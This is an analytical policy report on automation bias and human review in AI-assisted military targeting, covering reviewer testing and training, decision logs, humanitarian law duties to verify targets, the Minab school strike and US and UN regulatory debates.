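If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the flawed nominations planted to test them and correctly reject 21 real ones, they have probably missed about nine other real errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to detect as real ones. A planted nomination with coordinates in the sea would make reviewers look far better than they are. A good plant would copy a known failure, such as an outdated label or three reports that all come from one informant.

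Planted errors should also include cases where the software leaves something out, such as a clinic next to a valid target. Romeo and Conti cite a set of five studies in which people found it harder to notice targets the software had missed than to notice its false alarms.

Reviewing ten planted targets at 4.8 minutes each takes only 48 minutes of the team's day. The serious risk is that a planted target reaches the people who plan strikes, so the software has to remove every one after review without relying on the reviewer to have caught it. Planted targets may also keep reviewers alert, since they double the number of errors if the real error rate is 1 per cent. However, repeated failures did not stop the flight-simulator students from following wrong instructions.

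### Training on failures

In Skitka's second study, students trained on automation errors still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), compared with 3.84 for students given normal training. They were no better at noticing unannounced events.

Professional experience also helps, but not enough to replace other safeguards. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong software advice on mammograms reduced the accuracy of the least experienced from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of the most experienced from 82 to 46 per cent.

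Trainees' first impressions of a system can shape their trust in it for a long time. In another study in the review, 116 people used an AI system whose strengths or weaknesses appeared first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. A course that shows only spectacular failures could therefore lead operators to dismiss correct warnings about a clinic.

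Training would be more useful if operators practised with the conditions under which their own system fails, such as woodland, steep viewing angles or old records, mixed with cases where it is right. They would learn when to look harder instead of becoming suspicious of the system in general. One day of this training a month for ten reviewers takes 80 staff hours, the same as a full day of review by all ten.

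### Personal accountability

Commanders often respond to a mistake by making a named person answer for each approval. Research on whether this improves checking is contradictory, and Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, finds surprisingly little of it. The thesis lists an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) among those in which accountability improved performance.

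The experiment closest to targeting, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was 60 per cent reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80 per cent reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Professionals responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Pilots may feel responsible for their passengers without being told to, so an extra instruction would change little. The same could be true of officers who approve strikes.

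Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy for automation bias. They rely mainly on the hiring experiment, in which telling people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. Because they excluded conference papers and anything published before 2015, their conclusion is too strong for the whole literature, but it is still a good reason not to rely on accountability alone.

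Accountability can even encourage reviewers to approve the software's recommendations. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that an operator who overrides the software may take the blame if the decision goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the machine. A force could reduce this imbalance by judging reviewers on whether they made the required checks, not only on the outcome.

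This also requires that reviewers were able to make the checks. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* links negligence to following a system without consulting contrary evidence that was readily accessible. That description fits a reviewer who ignored a current photograph on her screen, but not one whose commander gave her 58 seconds and an outdated database.

### Logs that let an inquiry reconstruct a decision

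Nobody can judge a reviewer's checks fairly or learn from a mistake without a record of what happened. The article in War on the Rocks cites the 2021 American strike in Kabul, after which a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. It warns that this is impossible when software nominates targets by a process no one can trace.

| Question for the inquiry | What the log must contain |
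|---|---|
| What did the reviewer see? | A copy of the screen, with every label, score and warning |
| What was in the target record? | The version at that moment, with its sources and their dates |
| What did the software do? | The model version, settings, inputs and exact output |
| What did the reviewer do? | Which files she opened and for how long, her first judgment, her verdict and her reason |
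| Who overrode a safeguard? | The person's name, the time and the stated reason |
| How much pressure was there? | The length of the queue, the cases she had already handled and any orders about pace |
| What happened afterwards? | The assessment of the strike and any later correction of the record |

The log has to save the software's output because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model can give a different summary the next day, and the database may have changed. People involved in the strike must not be able to alter the log, so another office should hold a copy. For the school in Minab, a log like this would show whether Maven proposed the building or only displayed it, and whether anyone dismissed an alert.

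Detailed logs have drawbacks. A reviewer who knows that the system records how long she views each image may leave images open to appear thorough. A file that links every target to its sources would also be very valuable to an enemy, so only a few investigators should have access to all of it.

### The dispute over pace

The article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armed forces cannot benefit from AI-enabled targeting at machine speed while keeping their present form of oversight. It proposes that they redesign oversight, with governments agreeing in advance which judgments must stay human. AI could act as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. According to the article, this will probably require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with now.

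Amoroso and colleagues propose systems that deliberately slow down high-stakes decisions, backed by a treaty or at least by national doctrine. They distinguish decisions that are unavoidably urgent, as when a nuclear missile will arrive in under 30 minutes, from those that are rushed because commanders demand more output. They place the reported Israeli practice in Gaza in the second group. According to unnamed sources, the targeting division went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and its members felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

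They also doubt that faster software gives people more time to think. If software detects a missile launch three minutes earlier but people need four minutes to check whether the detection is real, people have one minute less to decide how to respond.

Slowing down review can lead to deaths, because a missile launcher may fire while its nomination waits in a queue. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten the 72-hour planning cycle so that aircraft can respond sooner to new needs. But haste can also lead to deaths, even when the strike is lawful. The article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander, responsible for scores of deaths, who is about to leave a known location and is in contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire. Killing him now may prevent his next attack but also end the talks.

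Only some targets are urgent, so a force can review those separately. Suppose 50 nominations a day are urgent and get two minutes each. Ten reviewers then have time to give 235 others a 20-minute check. That makes 285 a day, which is far fewer than 1,000 but not far below the average of about 340 strikes a day in the 2026 war with Iran. A force gains little by nominating targets faster than it can attack them, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply also speeds up.

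The redesigned version could handle all 1,000. If the red-team software flagged 100 nominations for a 20-minute check, the ten reviewers would have 3.1 minutes for each of the other 900. This is safe only if nearly all the invalid nominations are among the 100. Software that uses the same outdated database as the original recommendation would not flag the database's errors, and reviewers might treat every unflagged case as cleared.

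A force could test this in an exercise by planting 200 realistic errors and counting how many the software flags. If it flags 190, the force has a good case for using the flags to decide where reviewers spend their time. If it flags only 100, the other 100 would go to reviewers who have three minutes and little reason to suspect an error, and the force would need either more reviewers or fewer targets.

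## What law and military policy require

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to verify their targets and limits what they may do when in doubt. States wrote these rules decades before officers approved targets on a screen that showed a confidence score, and lawyers disagree about how far the rules allow an officer to rely on software.

### The duties to verify and to stop

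The main source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. If they learn that the target is not a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Under Article 50, if they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

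Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security considers this phrase critical because it requires attackers to assess what an object is now. If they doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not.

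This presumption helps only if somebody knows the building is normally a house or a school. An operator who reads "ammunition depot" in the target record has no reason to apply it. The protection therefore depends on how well someone verified the record.

The protocol binds the states that have ratified it, which include nearly every NATO member but not the United States, Israel, Iran or Turkey. Those four still have duties under customary law, which comes from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) uses customary law to apply two of these duties, verifying targets and cancelling or suspending attacks, to the 2026 war. Just Security also treats Article 57 as customary law.

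The presumptions are more contested. The Pentagon used to deny, in its Law of War Manual, that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since revising the manual in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is broader than the one in Article 52, which covers only objects normally used for civilian purposes. But an outdated database entry can also indicate that a target is a military objective. According to Just Security, the United States accepts an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful, so the dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to believe the entry.

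### What "feasible" means for a screen

What is feasible depends on the available time and resources and on the military situation. Just Security argues that the duty requires, at a minimum, reasonably current target data. Each rule is easier to follow if the software shows certain information, though none prescribes a screen design.

| Rule | What would help the operator follow it |
|---|---|
| Verify the target | The date and source of the evidence for the building's use, and a list of checks that nobody has made |
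| Cancel or suspend the attack | New information after approval, and a way to stop the strike in time |
| Treat a doubtful person as a civilian | An "unresolved" status, so that she does not have to choose between "combatant" and nothing |
| Presume civilian use of a normally civilian object | Any sign that the building is, or has become, a home, school or clinic |

If the date of the evidence is on the screen, reading it takes seconds and is probably feasible in any attack. A new satellite image may take hours. Waiting for one is usually feasible when the target is a fixed depot, but may not be when it is a launcher about to fire.

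An operator doesn't have to believe every warning from the software, but a warning gives her a reason for doubt, which she has to resolve if she can. For fixed sites that staff selected weeks before, checking the warnings is clearly feasible even if, as commanders may object, most are false alarms. If only one in 50 alerts about old records reveals a wrong label, and each alert takes five minutes to check, finding the wrong label takes about four hours of work.

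There is a good argument that commanders cannot rely on a shortage of time that they created themselves. If an order to hit 1,000 targets in a day leaves two minutes for each, a careful check may no longer be feasible for the operator. If the law accepted that limit as given, forces could lower their legal duties by buying faster software. But Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and Just Security notes that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies throughout planning, so the commander who sets the pace has to justify it.

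### Whether the law sets a level of certainty

No treaty sets a percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack. A post on the ICRC's law blog describes the usual standard in rules of engagement as positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. Either extreme would be unworkable as a numerical threshold. If any doubt ruled out an attack, a force could not attack a target with a 99 per cent chance of being valid. If "more likely than not" were enough, it could attack 1,000 targets, each with a 51 per cent chance of being valid, and expect 490 of them to be wrong.

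A force can still set a threshold as its own policy, such as the 0.99 derived earlier from the illustrative penalties. Passing the threshold would not complete the legal check, because the score may not account for the age of the record or the ambulances on the video. A low score would not be decisive either if an analyst had better evidence from another source.

Lawyers also disagree about how far people may rely on software for legal judgments. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law allows people to use automated tools to support such judgments, within limits. They ask whether relying on probabilities weakens duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack.

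In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) reject the assumption that decision support is harmless because it only assists a person. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that these systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

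The word "exclude" is hard to justify from reports that Israel disputes, especially as the experiments with military personnel found less deference than critics expect. The word "constrain" needs much less evidence. Even an operator who checks every nomination perfectly considers only the buildings the software nominates, in the order it ranks them. She has no say in which signs of enemy activity make a building a candidate, although that choice affects which civilians come under suspicion.

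### The legal assessment of Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, which an outdated record listed as part of a naval base, shows how these rules apply to a real error. No court has ruled on the strike. Just Security and Human Rights Watch based their assessments on press accounts of the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, so new facts could change their conclusions.

| Legal question | Test | Just Security's assessment |
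|---|---|---|
| Did the attack breach the duty to distinguish military from civilian objects? | The target must actually be a military objective, though the U.S. accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief | A breach on its face; a sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful |
| Did planners take all feasible precautions? | Everything feasible to verify the target | Hard to reconcile with data that was years old |
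| Was it a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court? | Intent and knowledge | Unlikely on the known facts |
| Are commanders criminally responsible for others' crimes? | They knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the violation | Unlikely unless someone specifically warned them |
| Did anyone commit dereliction of duty under U.S. military law? | A known duty that someone failed to perform, at least through negligence | The most realistic charge, if the failure can be tied to a person |

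The case on precautions is the strongest because the target was a fixed building, observers could get images of it, and unclassified pictures showed its civilian use. American targeting doctrine, as Just Security describes it, already requires officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an existing database label. On this account, staff broke an existing rule. Adding another rule that required the same things would help little unless the software or a superior enforced it.

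Human Rights Watch also finds a violation of the laws of war and rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". It considers such a violation a crime if it was deliberate or reckless, whereas Just Security considers even gross negligence insufficient for a crime under the Rome Statute. The United States is not a party to that treaty, but most of its allies are.

According to an unconfirmed report, commanders set aside alerts about old records. An alert that a record is old does not show that the building is a school, so it would probably not "clearly indicate" a violation. But it would make it harder to claim that nobody had reason to check, which could support a charge of dereliction or, on the broader view, recklessness.

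A commander whose system issues no warnings has less evidence against him after a mistake than one who ignored a warning, which creates an incentive to use systems without them. Investigators can weaken that incentive by asking why a system lacked warnings when they were feasible, as well as whether anyone dismissed one.

A dereliction charge also applies only to uniformed service members, so it would not cover civilian analysts or a contractor's engineers. Several people reportedly reviewed the building over the years without correcting the database, and a prosecutor would have to show which of them had a duty to correct it.

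If officers knew where the first missile had landed and could still have stopped the later ones, they had to reconsider the attack. If the missiles followed a fixed program with no human reassessment, that arrangement itself raises a serious concern about precautions, according to Just Security. An approval screen that stops updating once the operator approves an attack would raise the same concern.

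States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and American military rules require it too. Human Rights Watch wants the findings made public and says a government responsible for violations owes full reparation, including compensation. The state owes this even if no individual committed a crime.

### U.S. policy on weapons and on decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it sets out testing and review for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

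The directive regulates what a weapon does after someone activates it, and decision-support software does not fire anything. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and help to prioritise them. The same function can therefore fall inside the directive when it is part of a weapon and outside it when it runs on a separate screen in a headquarters, although this may make little difference to people at the target.

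Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the gap to a mistaken presumption that software preserves human judgment as long as it only shapes the decision to use force. They have a point, but the law of war and targeting doctrine still apply to every attack and target nomination, including those that software supports. No policy says how much testing such software needs before it may influence a strike, or what its users must be able to see.

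American policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" fighting force, and one of its projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. The strategy also calls for contracts that allow the military "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. Under such contracts a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law permits, so the open questions about what counts as feasible verification matter more.

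Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team on AI model assessment and oversight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that this team will develop a standard assessment framework, and they want more money for testing in the meantime. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

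### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is one of two international texts that address automation bias directly. The U.S. State Department issued it in November 2023, and other governments have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and training only partly corrects the bias.

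The second text is a draft from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts worked on it for three years. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that countries should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also called for understandable interfaces and for training in what the weapons can and cannot do.

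However, the draft covered only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. If Maven needs a person to order each attack, it falls outside this definition, no matter how little that person checks. A decision-support program linked to a weapon might fall inside it. On the last day of the talks, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a system that can fire by itself would count even if operators normally approve each shot.

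Delegations also argued over requirements that would help with provenance. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the final week, records Pakistan defending the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Its delegate argued that nobody can investigate an incident or hold a person accountable if the system's actions cannot be traced. Russia replied that several of these terms were unclear, and the United States objected that some other paragraphs misstated the law.

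The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the report a positive signal at a time of deep divisions. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft is therefore a record of the debate, not the agreed text.

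In November, the convention's members considered the report and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Any country can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus.

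The text that clearly covers decision support is therefore voluntary, while the talks that could still produce a binding instrument concern a different kind of system.

### Proposals for regulating decision support

Some governments think existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The argument is at least as strong for decision support, where a person still approves each attack. Lawyers found fault with the Minab strike without needing a special rule on AI, and a general duty to verify applies whether the information comes from an outdated paper map or from Maven.

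The law is hard to enforce because courts and investigators usually act after people have died and depend on records that armed forces keep secret. Blanchard and Bruun add that it may be difficult to reconstruct how software arrived at an output, especially if it influenced an early phase of targeting. Command responsibility is hard to establish without evidence of what the commander knew.

Technical standards could apply before a strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow their operators' intent, and test them in realistic simulations, including under time pressure. They also want readable records of the systems' reasoning, though a language model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. A useful test for the problem at Minab would have given the system an old record and a contradictory remark from another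 database and checked whether it blocked the nomination, whereas a test of image recognition would have missed the problem.

Legal review is another possible safeguard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to examine whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun write that it is unclear how far this covers decision-support software. The Red Cross argues that it should cover software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use weapons. The ICRC blog post calls for reviews as strict as those for weapons, but expresses doubt that they will suffice for systems that forces test in the field. A new model or a change in the target database can alter a system's recommendations overnight, so a review may not stay valid for years as it can for a fixed rifle design. Reviewers would have to decide which updates require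 a new review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Directive 3000.09 to set binding limits. It would name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Taken literally, the review requirement would slow a campaign considerably. If 1,000 nominations a day each needed a 20-minute review at three stages, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Supporters could reply that the rule is meant to make a force without enough reviewers attack fewer targets.

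Human Rights Watch proposes that forces should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. This is a sensible minimum, but it is easy to satisfy, because a decision no longer rests "solely" on AI if a person clicks to approve it or if it draws on an old entry written by a human analyst. The error at Minab began with such an entry, so the rule might not have stopped the strike. An expiry date for target records would have addressed the known failure more directly, whether or not AI was involved.

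States that want international rules also have to choose a forum. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, creating a separate process, or covering it only through general principles for military AI. The existing talks offer a decade of expertise, but they have mostly avoided rules for particular technologies, and widening their scope could dilute the discussions. A new process could cover data and human judgment in more detail, but it would take time and could produce contradictory rules. General principles are flexible but tend to lack specific safeguards.

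Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process. The outcome in November strengthens the case for one, because the experts now have only two years to finish an instrument on autonomous weapons, and any country can block a wider scope. National rules would be quicker. The Pentagon could extend its directive to decision support without Russia's consent, although a later administration could withdraw the change just as easily.
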